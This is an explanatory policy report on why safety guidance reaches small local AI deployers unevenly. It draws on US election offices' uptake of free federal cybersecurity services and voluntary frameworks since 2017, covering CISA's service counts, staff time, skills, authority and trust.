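# Why safety guidance reaches small local AI deployers unevenly, and what improves uptake

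## What is a small local deployer, and why study election offices?

A deployer is an organization that uses an artificial intelligence (AI) system in its own work, and a developer is the organization that built the system. Small deployers include a county office that drafts public notices with a chatbot, a clinic that transcribes appointments with AI software, and a ten-person firm that answers customers with an AI system. They typically get a finished product from another organization, and few employ anyone to check whether it is safe.

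Safety guidance is published advice on using a technology safely, such as a checklist, framework, toolkit or alert. It has no legal force of its own, so it helps only if someone in the office reads it and acts on it. How well an office can do that depends on its capacity, meaning the staff time, skills, money and authority it can put into a task outside its daily work. Authority is easy to overlook, but a clerk who knows which server needs an update may not be allowed to install it because the server belongs to the county's computer department.

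Uptake has four steps: awareness (the office hears of the guidance), sign-up (it asks for any help offered with it), implementation (it follows the advice) and upkeep (it keeps following it). An office can drop out at any step, so a single figure for "adoption" can be very misleading.

Much of the useful evidence on uptake comes from outside AI. Since 2017 the US federal government has offered free cybersecurity help to the thousands of local offices that run elections, and agencies, auditors and congressional committees have extensively documented how those offices responded.

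### One office, one piece of advice

It is ordinary for a county clerk's office to run elections, keep public records and issue licenses. *Election Security* (2020), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programs for Congress, describes this arrangement. Such an office might be advised to have its internet-facing systems scanned for known security flaws and to fix any that are found. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, offers election offices free security services, including this scanning.

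The clerk first has to hear about the service. In November 2019 CISA had 24 cybersecurity advisors in the field. They served 16 sectors, and elections were only part of one. A single advisor might cover a whole state or region. CISA officials told GAO that they could not meet every local election office individually, so they tried to reach many at once at conferences. A clerk who can't spare two days for a conference may never learn that the service exists.

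Signing up is quick, and CISA can start a scan within 24 hours, with no waiting list. The scan runs continually, and CISA notifies the office when the scan finds a possible flaw.

After a scan finds a flaw, somebody still has to install the update, or persuade the county's computer staff or an outside vendor to install it, possibly in the same week as an election. Researchers and attackers keep finding new flaws, so the notices keep coming. If the one employee who reads them retires and nobody takes over the mailbox, the office still counts as a user of the scanning service, but it is roughly as exposed as it was before it joined.

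Sign-ups are the easiest step to count, so most figures on federal help describe sign-ups or services delivered. The CISA figures that GAO published for 2018 and 2019 count services delivered, so an office that received the same service twice is counted twice. They can also understate uptake because, as GAO points out, offices that passed up CISA's services may have received similar ones from their state's technology department or a contractor. Sign-up figures alone therefore don't prove whether offices ignored the advice or acted on it, for example by patching a server.

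### Who runs American elections

The United States has no national body that runs its elections. The Congressional Research Service's *The State and Local Role in Election Administration* (2019) reports that states mostly make the rules, while localities mostly carry them out and pay most of the cost, with varying help from their states. The Government Accountability Office counted about 10,300 local election jurisdictions in 2020.

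The local election office is usually a county office. Counties have the main responsibility for elections in 36 states, according to the National Association of Counties (NACo). In New England the job tends to fall to towns and cities, while Alaska and Delaware run elections largely from the state level. In about a third of states, two or more local offices share the work. Michigan, for example, divides it among clerks and election commissions at both the county and the city or township level. Anyone who wants to send advice to local election offices therefore first has to find out which offices are responsible in each place.

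Election offices register voters, recruit and train poll workers, test equipment and count ballots. In most states they also choose and buy their own voting technology. This makes them much like AI deployers, because they answer to the public for a system that someone else built. The Congressional Research Service notes that big and small jurisdictions have different advantages and problems, including where they can find specialized expertise.

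The Constitution lets states set the times, places and manner of congressional elections, but Congress can alter most of those rules. The president has no assigned role in supervising these elections, as Harvard's Ash Center notes in *Who's in Charge of Congressional Elections?* Congress has used its power several times. The Help America Vote Act of 2002 (HAVA), for example, requires every state to keep a statewide voter registration database and to offer a provisional ballot to voters whose eligibility is unclear.

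On security, by contrast, the federal government offers help but does not give orders. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Role in U.S. Campaigns and Elections* (2025), the Department of Homeland Security has no regulatory authority over federal elections, and the Election Assistance Commission (EAC), which distributes federal election grants and publishes voluntary guidance, generally may not make rules. Information-sharing centers (ISACs) are membership bodies that provide threat warnings and security services to one sector. EI-ISAC served election offices, and MS-ISAC serves state and local governments in general. A local office could turn down any of this help without breaking a federal rule.

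### From the 2016 intrusions to the 2025 cuts

In mid-July 2016 Illinois officials noticed an unusual amount of data leaving the website of the state's voter registry. Someone had broken into the registration database and taken records. The FBI investigated, and in August it sent state technical staff a list of the internet addresses used in the attack. The Department of Homeland Security and MS-ISAC then asked states to search their logs for those addresses. Those searches, together with the department's own network data, turned up another 20 states. By late September the department had determined that Russian government hackers had potentially targeted election-related networks in 21 states.

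That account comes from the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* (2019). The committee found no evidence that anyone had changed votes or manipulated voting machines, though it cautioned that its view was limited. The scanning probably reached more than 21 states. Michael Daniel, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, had concluded by late August 2016 that the Russians had tried all 50.

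The committee criticized the federal warnings because they "did not provide enough information or go to the right people." Technicians could use the alerts to block the listed addresses, but the alerts gave states no clear reason to take this threat more seriously than the last one and did not sufficiently warn the officials who run elections. Much of the effort therefore failed at the awareness stage of uptake. The committee also described a mismatch that later help would have to address. State and local administrators are best placed to inspect their own systems but often lack the expertise or resources. Federal agencies have both, but the law restricts what they can see inside domestic networks.

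On January 6, 2017, the secretary of homeland security designated election infrastructure as critical infrastructure, the federal label for systems that the country can't easily do without. This gave election offices higher priority for cybersecurity help. In *Statement by Secretary Jeh Johnson on the Designation of Election Infrastructure*, Johnson (2017) promised no takeover, regulation or oversight, offered assistance "only for those who request it," and acknowledged that many state and local officials opposed the move. The National Association of Secretaries of State, whose members include many states' chief election officials, voted against it the next month, arguing that the Constitution leaves the regulation of elections to the states.

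The suspicion seems to have faded fairly quickly. GAO interviewed election officials from eight states for its 2020 audit. Officials from five said their relationship with CISA had improved markedly since early 2017, and none said it had worsened.

Much of the support for election security dates from 2018. EI-ISAC opened in February, CISA took its present form in November, and Congress provided $380 million for states to strengthen cybersecurity and replace vulnerable voting machines. This was the first new HAVA money since 2010, according to the Election Assistance Commission's *Election Security Grant* (2025). Congress provided more in 2020 and in every year from 2022 to 2025, bringing the total, with interest, to more than $1.07 billion (Congressional Research Service, 2026). These HAVA grants, called Election Security Grants since 2018, go to states and territories, so a county benefits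 only if its state passes the money on or spends it on the county's behalf.

In 2025 the Trump administration withdrew much of the help. ABC News (2026), in *40 days to midterms, election officials say new US cyber plan comes too late*, reported that it cut about 1,000 employees from CISA and $10 million from two cybersecurity initiatives, one of them for state and local election officials. The cuts came without a major change in election law. The Congressional Research Service observes that the department's election work has grown and shrunk through policy, with few changes to the underlying statutes. Offices that relied on the free services had no legal claim to keep them.

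### Why this record is useful for AI, and where it is weak

Election offices are becoming AI deployers themselves. In the *Local Election Officials Survey* (2026) by the Brennan Center, a New York law and policy institute, 16 percent of local election officials reported using AI in their work in early 2026. But their security record would be worth studying even if none of them used AI.

Thousands of small offices received the same offer of free advice over the same few years. They differed in size, wealth, state law and skill, so researchers can compare those that responded with those that didn't. Some got free scans, some benefited from grants, some had a visit from a security specialist, and some received a binding order from their state. Agencies and auditors measured some of the results by counting memberships, services delivered and dollars spent. The 2025 cuts also allow a rough look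 at the fourth step, because they show what offices keep doing once the free help ends.

The record has no control group, and nobody assigned offices at random to receive a scan or a visit. Most of the offices that got help had asked for it, and an office that asks probably has someone with the time to do so. If those offices later look more secure, the help may be the reason, or they may have had more capacity to begin with. Comparing offices of similar size and budget reduces this uncertainty but doesn't remove it.

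The available opinions are skewed in a similar way. The people GAO interviewed were mostly pleased with CISA, but they represented eight states and only three local jurisdictions, each the largest in its state. GAO warned that their answers don't generalize. The answers are least informative about two-person offices that never contacted CISA.

The record also lacks a good measure of harm prevented. People care most about altered votes, but the Senate committee found no evidence of any in 2016, before most of the help existed, so there was no visible harm to reduce. Break-ins could be counted instead, but they were few. Samuel Liles, a Homeland Security official, testified that intruders had got into "a small number of the networks." If a handful of 10,300 offices suffer a break-in, a service could halve the risk and the difference would still be hard to tell from luck.

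The count of attacks is also unreliable. In 2016 the department relied almost entirely on states to report scanning of their own systems. An office that keeps poor logs reports nothing and looks safe, while one that installs better monitoring may appear to be attacked more often. The committee's judgment that federal help had "likely been effective," particularly for states that used the department's security assessments, was therefore an informed opinion made without before-and-after figures on attacks.

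The election record can support narrower findings about which offices signed up, which made a recommended change and which kept it. Even these findings need some care when applied to AI. A scan gives the clerk a list of known flaws, many with a known fix. AI guidance often requires more judgment, such as deciding whether a chatbot's answers about polling hours are reliable enough to show voters. If following AI guidance takes more skill and time than installing an update, the uptake figures from election security are more likely to be too high for AI than too low.

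## What federal cybersecurity help was offered, and how many offices took it?

CISA provided its free services only when someone requested them. A clerk who asked might get a printed poster or a team of testers who tried to break into the county's network. Counts of CISA's services group all of these together, so it helps to know what each one required of the office.

### What each service asks of an office

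The least intensive help in CISA's *Election Infrastructure Security Resource Guide* (2020) is a poster that CISA staff and election officials design together through a program called Last Mile. It covers the office's systems, the risks to them and the measures that should reduce those risks. CISA prints full-size copies for free, and officials can display them for staff, voters and lawmakers. The poster may prompt useful action, but it is not a check of the office's systems.

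An office can start vulnerability scanning by sending one email, according to a leaflet from CISA (2024). It then gets a weekly report listing its open flaws, the ones it has already fixed, and recommended repairs.

In a phishing assessment, CISA tests how an office's staff respond to fake emails like those criminals use to steal passwords. Some are easier to spot than others, and the office learns what share of its staff clicked on each type.

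Remote penetration testing goes further, with testers trying to break in through the office's public-facing systems and then reporting what they found and how to fix it. An on-site risk and vulnerability assessment can also test the wireless network, server and database settings, whether employees can be tricked, and whether anyone notices the intrusion. The office has to host the CISA team, and the work takes more days than a remote test.

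CISA also runs interview-based reviews. The oldest, the Cyber Resilience Review, covers 10 areas, including how an organization tracks its equipment, handles incidents and trains staff. The office must give 10 business days' notice and set aside one full business day, and it gets the results within 30 days. CISA lists eight roles that should take part, including IT security, IT operations, risk management and procurement. A large county can fill these roles with different people, but the staff of a two-person clerk's office would have to cover all eight themselves or have the county's IT staff give up the day too. An office can also do the review without a CISA interviewer. Two similar services examine how an organization manages its vendors and how it measures up against more than 80 security controls.

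CISA's exercises vary the most in length, from two-hour discussions to drills lasting several days. In a tabletop exercise, officials talk through an invented crisis, such as a hacked results page on election night, and work out who would do what. CISA publishes a kit that an office can use without outside help. It also holds a national exercise each year called Tabletop the Vote. The 2019 exercise lasted three days and drew 47 states, and local officials could join by video. Training was easier to fit in. GAO reports that 1,201 people had completed CISA's online course for election officials by November 2019, but that count doesn't give the share of offices, because several people in one office may have taken it.

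Some of the help covers physical security. CISA's staff inspect the places where election offices store voting machines, count ballots and receive the public. The short version of this inspection, the Security Assessment at First Entry, produces a report in under two hours, according to *Election Security Services*, CISA's web page for election offices.

### From a regional adviser to a technical team

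An office's usual contact was a CISA advisor based in its region. In late 2019, CISA had 24 cybersecurity advisors and 100 protective security advisors, who work on the security of buildings and people. Advisors talked with officials, suggested services that might suit them and carried out some assessments themselves, mainly those based on interviews.

Staff at headquarters did the more technical work. One branch ran the scans and on-site assessments, and another responded to break-ins. For anything beyond scanning, the person who tested a county's network was often not the adviser who knew the county. An office could also email headquarters directly. CISA told GAO that election offices got priority over requesters from other sectors, but the wait depended on the service.

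CISA later changed this arrangement to reach more offices. According to its review of 2024, it hired 10 regional election security advisors, all former election officials, with more than 200 years of combined experience. CISA's *Election Infrastructure Subsector-Specific Plan* (2024) also describes a "more scalable" approach, in which an office gets access to more intensive services as it completes the basic ones. This saves expert time, but an office has to show some capacity before it can get the most thorough help.

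### The 2018 and 2019 counts

GAO published CISA's counts for 2018 and for 2019 up to November 6. The last column of the table gives each local figure as a share of the roughly 10,300 local election jurisdictions.

| Service | What the office had to do | States | Local jurisdictions | Local share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last Mile poster | Help tailor the content | 19 | 1,202 | 11.7% |
| Vulnerability scanning | Sign up, then act on weekly reports | 40 | 161 | 1.6% |
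| Remote penetration test | Schedule the test, then act on the findings | 4 | 44 | 0.4% |
| On-site risk and vulnerability assessment | Host a team, then act on the findings | 26 | 20 | 0.2% |
| Phishing assessment | Let CISA test the staff by email | 10 | 5 | 0.05% |

These percentages are upper limits, because CISA counted services rather than offices. The number of jurisdictions is also uncertain. CISA counted only 7,997 in September 2020, according to the DHS inspector general's audit *DHS Has Secured the Nation’s Election Systems, but Work Remains* (2020). Using that count, scanning reached at most 2 percent of local offices and posters at most 15 percent, so the results change little.

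Far fewer offices took the services that required more work. For every local office that had an on-site assessment, about two had a remote test, eight had scanning and 60 had a poster. States had 26 on-site assessments and four remote tests, while local offices had 20 on-site assessments and 44 remote tests. CISA had introduced the remote test as a lighter alternative, and its officials told GAO that smaller jurisdictions sometimes preferred it. Officials from three of the eight states that GAO interviewed also said it was difficult to find time for the heavier services, and one of those states held seven to nine elections in years without a federal election.

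Phishing assessments don't fit this pattern. Local offices had only five, though letting CISA send test emails is surely less work than hosting a team. Part of the reason may be how CISA counted them. A remote penetration test can include a phishing assessment, so some of the 44 offices that had a remote test may also have had their staff tested for phishing.

The services that take more effort from an office also use more of CISA's own staff time, and the inspector general found that limited staffing had restricted the agency's ability to provide more assessments. A shortage of testers therefore probably explains some of the gap between scanning and on-site assessments. The table doesn't distinguish offices that wanted an assessment and couldn't get one from offices that never asked.

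The 1,202 local posters may owe more to decisions in 19 states than to separate decisions by clerks. Easterly (2024), in *An Update on Foreign Threats to the 2024 Elections*, told senators as CISA's director that the agency delivers its Last Mile products through state election offices, so one cooperative state official could presumably bring in dozens of counties at once.

Scanning is the clearest test of demand because it had no waiting list and needed no visit. Neither CISA's staffing nor the election calendar can explain why local offices signed up for it only 161 times in nearly two years. Most of them either hadn't heard of it, didn't want it, or already got it from someone else.

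### Was somebody else doing the job?

In some states, every county uses one voter registration platform that the state manages. A single scan of that platform covers the kind of system that hackers broke into in Illinois in 2016, and the counties have no registration database of their own to enroll. With up to 40 states using the scans, many counties had some protection that the local column doesn't show. But a state's scan wouldn't normally cover a county's own website or email server, which an attacker can use to mislead voters or get further into the county's network.

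A county's computer department may also have enrolled all of the county's internet addresses. CISA could then scan the election website without the election office appearing in its election count, or even knowing about the scans. At the end of 2024, CISA was sending weekly scan reports to almost 1,000 "election infrastructure stakeholders," a group that includes states and private vendors as well as local offices. As of June 2025, nearly 5,000 localities received its vulnerability scanning, according to StateTech's *New CISA Data Highlights Agency’s Value to States, Localities* (2025). That figure includes school districts and utilities, so it doesn't show how many counties were enrolled.

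The smallest election jurisdictions have a few hundred registered voters and the largest has more than 4.7 million, but the percentage of offices that signed up counts them equally. A town clerk who keeps paper records and phones results in to the county has little use for a scan of internet-facing systems. Excluding such offices could raise the 2019 sign-up rate, but not by enough to matter. If half of the 10,300 jurisdictions had no internet-facing systems of their own, the 161 sign-ups would still be only about 3 percent of the rest. The rate would reach half only if just 322 offices in the country had anything to scan.

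A survey avoids some of these problems by asking officials directly. In spring 2023 the Brennan Center surveyed 852 local election officials and weighted the answers to represent the whole field. Twenty-nine percent had heard of CISA's scanning, and 49 of them, about 6 percent of everyone surveyed, worked in an office that had received it. Six percent of 10,300 offices would be roughly 600, which is between CISA's counts of 161 in 2019 and almost 1,000 in 2024. Of the 49 officials, only 10 said their office had carried out every recommendation, and three said it had carried out none.

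These answers suggest that of every 100 local offices, roughly 29 knew of scanning, six had it, and one had done everything CISA recommended. The last figure is based on 10 people, and an office that fixed only the most serious flaws may be quite safe. The largest drop was at awareness, but only about a fifth of the officials who knew of scanning worked in an office that used it. The survey can't settle the question of county enrollment, since a clerk may not know what the computer department has signed up for.

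### Counts since 2023

CISA provided far more help before the 2024 election. In her May 2024 testimony, Easterly reported more than 340 cybersecurity assessments, 520 physical security assessments and 220 trainings since the start of 2023. By the end of 2024, CISA put the totals at over 700 cybersecurity assessments, nearly 1,300 physical assessments and over 500 trainings, plus 200 tabletop exercises. The agency did more than half of the assessments and trainings in roughly the last seven months of the two years, after the new election advisors had started and as the presidential election approached.

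Scanning didn't grow in the same way. Easterly said in May that nearly 1,000 election organizations were receiving scan reports, and CISA reported almost 1,000 at the end of the year. These rounded numbers could hide a modest increase, but the surge in assessments seems to have brought in few new scanning users. The 2024 figure is about five times the 201 scanning services that states and local offices received in 2018 and 2019. CISA put the number of election jurisdictions at over 8,000 in 2024, so even if every user was a local office, scanning had reached at most about 12 percent of them.

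The assessment totals may also overstate how many offices got help. CISA counts physical assessments by location, so a county with an office, a warehouse and a counting center could account for three. If each of the 1,300 physical assessments had been in a different jurisdiction, they would have reached about 13 percent of the 10,300 jurisdictions. The 700 cybersecurity assessments reached at most about 7 percent, and some of those assessments went to states and vendors.

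Physical security help seems to have been easier to accept. The short inspection takes under two hours and needs nobody with technical skills, and officials had a pressing reason to want it. On Election Day 2024, two-thirds of Arizona's counties received bomb threats. Every county in the state had already worked with CISA on measures such as camera placement and emergency plans, according to Votebeat's *Trump’s cuts to federal cybersecurity agency CISA leave election officials worried* (2025). In Brazos County, Texas, a CISA expert assessed the election office's physical security in 2024. Trudy Hancock, who runs elections there, said small counties couldn't afford such a visit themselves.

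None of the federal totals separates small offices from large ones, so they can't show whether the growth reached the offices with the least capacity. The closest substitute is a breakdown by assessment type that CISA gave StateTech, which covers all local public bodies, including schools and utilities. Between 2023 and 2024, Cyber Resilience Reviews fell from more than 90 to about 30, assessments of vendor risks from more than 30 to about 10, and surveys of security controls from more than 80 to about 25. Over the same period, use of a newer assessment intended for small and medium-sized organizations, based on CISA's cybersecurity performance goals, rose from more than 160 to nearly 400.

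The four types add up to roughly 360 assessments in 2023 and 465 in 2024. Localities got more help, and most of it was designed for smaller organizations. That fits the idea that offices accept what they have time for, but CISA was also promoting its more scalable model in those years, so we can't tell from the totals what offices preferred and what advisers recommended.

Newer counts for elections are hard to find. In February 2026 the National Conference of State Legislatures reported 1,300 physical assessments, 700 cybersecurity assessments and 500 trainings since 2023, according to CyberScoop's *As feds pull back, states look inward for election security support*. These totals match CISA's figures from the end of 2024, and *Written Statement of Lawrence D. Norden* (2026) also dates the two assessment totals to 2023 and 2024 alone. The 2026 figures therefore probably include little or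 nothing from 2025.

Officials disagree about how much CISA still provides. Its acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala, told Congress in January 2026 that its election security services "remain fully in place," while the National Conference of State Legislatures described them as "less available." Three state election officials said that CISA had stopped providing election-focused cybersecurity support, according to NOTUS's *States Are Struggling to Replace the Election Cybersecurity Infrastructure Trump Dismantled*. Landers (2026) reported in *State voting officials join CISA security call with election 85 days away* that CISA has lost about a third of its workforce since the start of Trump's second term.

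Both sides may be partly right, because some services depend on staff more than others. Scans run automatically once an office has enrolled, while assessments take an expert's time. West Virginia's experience fits this. Dave Tackett, the chief information officer for its secretary of state, told CyberScoop that scans were the only recurring service the office relied on CISA for, and that the cutbacks had affected it less than other states. He said that help with incidents and intelligence sharing had "maybe diminished somewhat."

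## Why did small offices make less use of voluntary guidance?

With vulnerability scanning, CISA's computers searched for weaknesses and the office only had to fix what they found. A voluntary framework, which is a structured list of recommended practices, leaves nearly all of the work to the office. The three main ones for election offices are a general cybersecurity framework, a handbook written for elections, and a set of guidelines for voting machines.

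No one seems to have counted how many offices follow each framework, either overall or by size. The closest substitute is a question about cybersecurity training in the Elections & Voting Information Center's *2023 Local Election Official Survey Crosstabs*. In jurisdictions with up to 5,000 registered voters, 9 percent of officials said they had no experience with such training or that it didn't apply to them, compared with fewer than 2 percent in jurisdictions with more than 100,000 voters. Attending a training session takes much less effort than following a framework, so the gap for frameworks is probably wider.

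### Three frameworks and the work they involve

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops technical standards, publishes the Cybersecurity Framework for organizations of every kind. The framework lists desirable results under five headings: identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Version 1.1 has 23 categories, such as access control and recovery planning, and 108 subcategories. An organization writes down which results it achieves now (its current profile), decides which it wants to achieve (its target profile) and plans how to close the gap.

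*Cybersecurity Framework Election Infrastructure Profile* (Brady, Howell and colleagues, 2024) adapts this catalog to elections. Work on it began with a two-day workshop in August 2019, where participants agreed on 10 objectives, such as maintaining voter registration and conducting audits, and picked the three most important categories for each. The finished document came out more than four years later and also ranks the subcategories for each objective. An office is supposed to adjust the objectives and rankings to its own circumstances and then compare its practices with them, so there is no standard it can simply meet. Checking 108 subcategories against 10 objectives would take more than 1,000 small judgments, although most offices would presumably stop at the high priorities.

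The Center for Internet Security, the nonprofit that operated EI-ISAC, gave election offices a shorter account of the same process in its *Election Security Spotlight*. It advised them to start by building a current profile and noted that they could choose a modest target. This freedom suits an office with a security manager, but a clerk without one still has to work out what target would be sensible.

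The Center for Internet Security also published *A Handbook for Elections Infrastructure Security* in 2018. It covers the equipment election offices use, including election management systems, the software that designs ballots and reports results. It is more like a to-do list than NIST's catalog is. An office compares its equipment and procedures with the recommended practices and adds what is missing. The office doesn't have to set its own targets, but someone still has to make every change.

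The third framework is the Voluntary Voting System Guidelines, which the Help America Vote Act requires the EAC to maintain. They set requirements for testing voting machines, covering security as well as ordinary functions such as handling ballots in several languages. They bind only where a state adopts them, for example by letting counties buy only certified machines. The manufacturer does most of the work, because it has to design a machine that passes the tests. The clerk mainly has to buy a certified machine and keep using it in its certified form. This is by far the lightest burden of the three, but the guidelines don't help secure the office's email or website.

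### Time and skill

The most direct evidence on staff time comes from the same center's 2024 survey, which 659 of the 3,105 sampled officials answered. *Today's Election Administration Landscape* (Gronke, Manson and colleagues, 2025) reports that officials in the smallest jurisdictions spend most of their time on other duties, such as recording deeds and titles. They spend about four hours a week on election work outside election periods and about 20 during them.

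Gronke and colleagues also report a median of 60 hours a week at the peak, in a passage that discusses small and large offices together. That figure appears to apply to the large offices, because the peak median in the 2023 survey was 25 hours in the smallest jurisdictions and 60 in the largest. These are the hours worked by the official who answered the survey. The table gives the 2023 results by size.

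| Registered voters | Share of all jurisdictions | Median weekly election hours outside election periods | Median weekly election hours at the peak | Offices with no more than one full-time employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5,000 | 57% | 4 | 25 | 77% |
| 5,001 to 25,000 | 27% | 10 | 35 | 22% |
| 25,001 to 100,000 | 11% | 30 | 50 | 5% |
| More than 100,000 | 5% | 40 | 60 | 0% |

Officials in the smallest jurisdictions were less likely than those in the next size group to say their job kept them too busy for professional development (about 22 percent versus 30 percent) and more likely to call their workload reasonable (half versus 38 percent). They were probably judging the job as they do it now, which for many includes little security work, so lack of time may still be an obstacle. Adding a framework could make a four-hour week unmanageable.

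Lack of technical skill is a separate problem from lack of time, because an official who has time to read guidance may still not know how to apply it. Brady and colleagues advise readers of their election profile that some background in election technology is useful and that knowledge of cybersecurity concepts helps. A county with a security specialist has that knowledge, but in the smallest jurisdictions a town or county clerk typically runs elections, and more than half of these officials work part-time.

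In the 2024 survey, officials in the smallest jurisdictions put training and professional development first among uses for a lasting increase in funding. Those in the largest jurisdictions chose buildings, and those in middle-sized ones chose equipment and technology. The answers suggest that small offices see their own knowledge as a limit, though they don't prove a demand for security courses, because the question covered training of every kind.

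### Who controls the systems

Even a clerk with enough time and skill may lack the authority to follow the framework. The election profile covers registration databases, voting machines, storage sites and polling places, and an office may control few of these. The state may run the database, a vendor may maintain the machines, and some storage sites are in schools or churches. The clerk then has to persuade other people to act.

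The federal threat briefings are the best-documented example. Before the 2018 elections, the Department of Homeland Security gave 97 intelligence briefings to state and territorial election officials and 193 to local ones. The RAND Corporation, a research organization, reviewed the federal effort under contract. According to GAO's summary, RAND concluded that the classified briefings didn't always contain recommendations that officials could act on, and that the department didn't always produce an unclassified version. Many of the people who maintained those officials' computers had no security clearance, so an official could leave a briefing worried and be unable to tell the IT staff why.

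RAND wrote only that the practice "may have hindered" communication. Some officials in two of the eight states that GAO contacted complained that the briefings contained only information that was already public. CISA later arranged for two private security firms to give webinars based on unclassified information, which any official could repeat to a technician.

There is little other evidence for this cause. Arrangements vary so much between counties that it's hard to say how often a clerk's lack of authority stops a change. That lack of authority also doesn't always hurt small offices, since a town whose county runs its computers may be better protected than one with full control but no technician.

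### Awareness and trust

CISA relied on conferences for outreach, and these reach large offices much better than small ones. GAO reported that CISA attended every cybersecurity event held by the Election Center, a national association of election officials. In the 2023 survey, 59 percent of officials in jurisdictions with more than 250,000 voters belonged to that association, compared with 0.4 percent in jurisdictions with up to 5,000 voters. Forty-two percent of officials in these smallest jurisdictions belonged to no professional election organization, and a third normally attended no meetings.

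Yet 80 percent of the smallest group said they felt well informed about training opportunities, the same share as in the largest. This answer shouldn't count for much, because people can't report missing advice they don't know exists. But it does fit with where they get their training. More than 60 percent get continuing training from a state program, and about as many get it from a state association, so they may never see a federal document that the state doesn't pass on.

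Distrust of the federal government was the early explanation for low uptake. *Progress Made, But Additional Efforts Are Needed to Secure the Election Infrastructure* (2019), an audit by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, listed state and local officials' "historic mistrust" of federal help among the main obstacles. The audit also explains why trust grew slowly. One adviser covered six states, and advisers also had to prepare for events such as the Super Bowl and the Indianapolis 500. State and local officials told the auditors that thin staffing made it harder to build relationships.

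Distrust probably explains the slow start better than it explains the difference between large and small offices. Relations with CISA had improved by 2020, yet few local offices were using its scans in 2024. Officials who disliked federal involvement could instead use the handbook, which came from a private nonprofit, although one with federal funding.

There is weak evidence that officials in small jurisdictions are more distrustful. In 2023, 45 percent of officials in the smallest jurisdictions were confident that votes nationwide had been counted as intended in 2022, compared with 84 percent in the largest. Officials who doubt other places' elections may well be more likely to refuse help from a federal agency, but these figures don't measure that.

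### Advice written for larger organizations

RAND's review also found that CISA hadn't adequately tailored its services, which could have made it harder for CISA to work within the time and resources of customers such as local election offices. RAND consulted federal staff, EI-ISAC, associations of state officials and equipment vendors, so the criticism on behalf of local offices came mostly from people outside those offices. In November 2019, CISA's draft plan for the 2020 elections still dealt with only three of the problems RAND had identified, and tailoring wasn't one of them.

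One of the three large jurisdictions that GAO interviewed also found EI-ISAC's emails too general for its circumstances. If an office of that size has trouble applying general advice, a part-time clerk will find it harder.

The survey answers complicate the explanation that guidance fits small offices poorly. Only about 15 percent of officials in the smallest jurisdictions said it was hard to find election training that suited their jurisdiction's needs, compared with 27 percent in jurisdictions with 25,001 to 100,000 voters. State programs provide much of this training, and their staff probably know the state's small counties well. Poor fit may be a weakness of national frameworks in particular and matter little for state or local advice.

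### Why free advice costs a small office more

Numbers make these causes easier to compare. The example below assumes that an expert has already reduced a framework to a short list. The hours are also assumptions, chosen to be fairly low.

| Practice | Assumed hours |
|---|---|
| Read the guidance and decide which parts apply | 6 |
| List every system and account, and who looks after each | 8 |
| Require a second login step, such as a code, on all accounts | 4 |
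| Set up backups and test them | 6 |
| Write a plan for a break-in and rehearse it | 10 |
| Agree with the county's IT staff and vendors on who installs updates | 6 |
| **Total to set up** | **40** |
| Upkeep: handle alerts, scan reports, old accounts and backups | 4 every four weeks |

If we also assume that an office has 40 weeks a year outside election periods, upkeep adds another 40 hours, bringing the first-year total to 80. A clerk who spends four hours a week on elections has 160 hours in those 40 weeks, so the list takes half of them. A team of five working full-time on elections has 8,000 hours, so the list takes 1 percent.

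The larger office has more accounts and machines. If everything on the list takes its team three times as long as it takes the clerk, the share of the team's time rises to 3 percent. The team would have to spend 4,000 hours on the list, 50 times as long as the clerk, before it gave up the same share of its time. Some practices do take longer in a larger office, but reading the guidance and writing a plan take hardly any longer, so the time required is largely fixed.

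Suppose that all officials care equally about security and will each give it a tenth of their election hours outside election periods. The team has 800 hours and finishes easily. An official with the median 30 hours a week, typical of jurisdictions with 25,001 to 100,000 voters, has 120 hours and also finishes. The clerk with a four-hour week has 16. That is enough to read the guidance and list the office's systems, with two hours left over, but neither step makes the office safer. The results are very uneven even though the guidance is free and nobody is lazy or suspicious of it.

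NIST's method also begins with a description of the present state, which suits an organization that will eventually finish the whole process. An office with only 16 hours would do better to skip the inventory, spend four hours on the second login step and six on backups, and leave the rest.

In the 5,001 to 25,000 group, the median official spends 10 hours a week on elections outside election periods, so a tenth of that time comes to 40 hours over the 40 weeks. That is enough for set-up or upkeep, but not both. Gronke and colleagues are particularly worried about middle-sized offices, which they describe as "too small to make the next leap in staffing or technology." These offices are also too large to keep running elections as they always have. One more employee would solve the problem in the example, but a county can't easily hire a security specialist for a tenth of a full-time job.

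The Elections & Voting Information Center found a similar problem in voter education. Middle-sized offices have too many voters to answer each one in person and too few staff to employ a communications specialist. Only a quarter of officials said they had enough time and resources both to educate voters and to run the election, and those in middle-sized offices were the least likely to say so. The parallel with security is an inference. Offices seem to have enough money for the basic job, since 86 percent of officials said they had enough to run the election, with almost no difference by office size.

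The example is weak because the clerk could spend more than the four hours a week now spent on elections. About 40 percent of officials in the smallest jurisdictions have full-time jobs with other duties. For a clerk who works 40 hours a week, the list takes 5 percent of working time outside election periods, and much of the work would also protect the deeds and licenses. That is a far more reasonable request, though still five times the share of time the larger team gives up. Whoever sets the clerk's priorities would also have to agree.

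The voting machine guidelines avoid most of this difficulty. A manufacturer pays once to get a model through testing and spreads the cost over every county that buys it, so a town with 2,000 voters doesn't have to read the requirements.

### Do small offices need less security?

Another plausible explanation is that small offices face less risk and sensibly do less about it. Eighty hours of work comes to about 2.4 minutes per voter in a town of 2,000 and about half a second per voter in a county of 500,000. If the benefit depends on the number of voters protected, the first 80 hours should go to the county. Some small offices also have little online that could be attacked.

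Hostile attention seems to concentrate on large jurisdictions. In the 2023 survey, 55 percent of officials in the largest jurisdictions called misinformation a serious problem, compared with 13 percent in the smallest. In 2024, seven in ten officials in the largest jurisdictions reported personal harassment, about twice the share among all officials. Officials in the largest jurisdictions were also more likely to rate cybersecurity training very or extremely important (about 81 percent, compared with 55 percent in the smallest).

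Unlike harassers, however, hackers often don't choose their targets by name. An automated search for outdated software finds it wherever it is, and a criminal who locks up a county's files for ransom has little reason to care how many voters live there. A small office may also have a login to a registration system that the whole state shares. The risk then depends partly on the state's size, and the office's precautions protect voters across the state.

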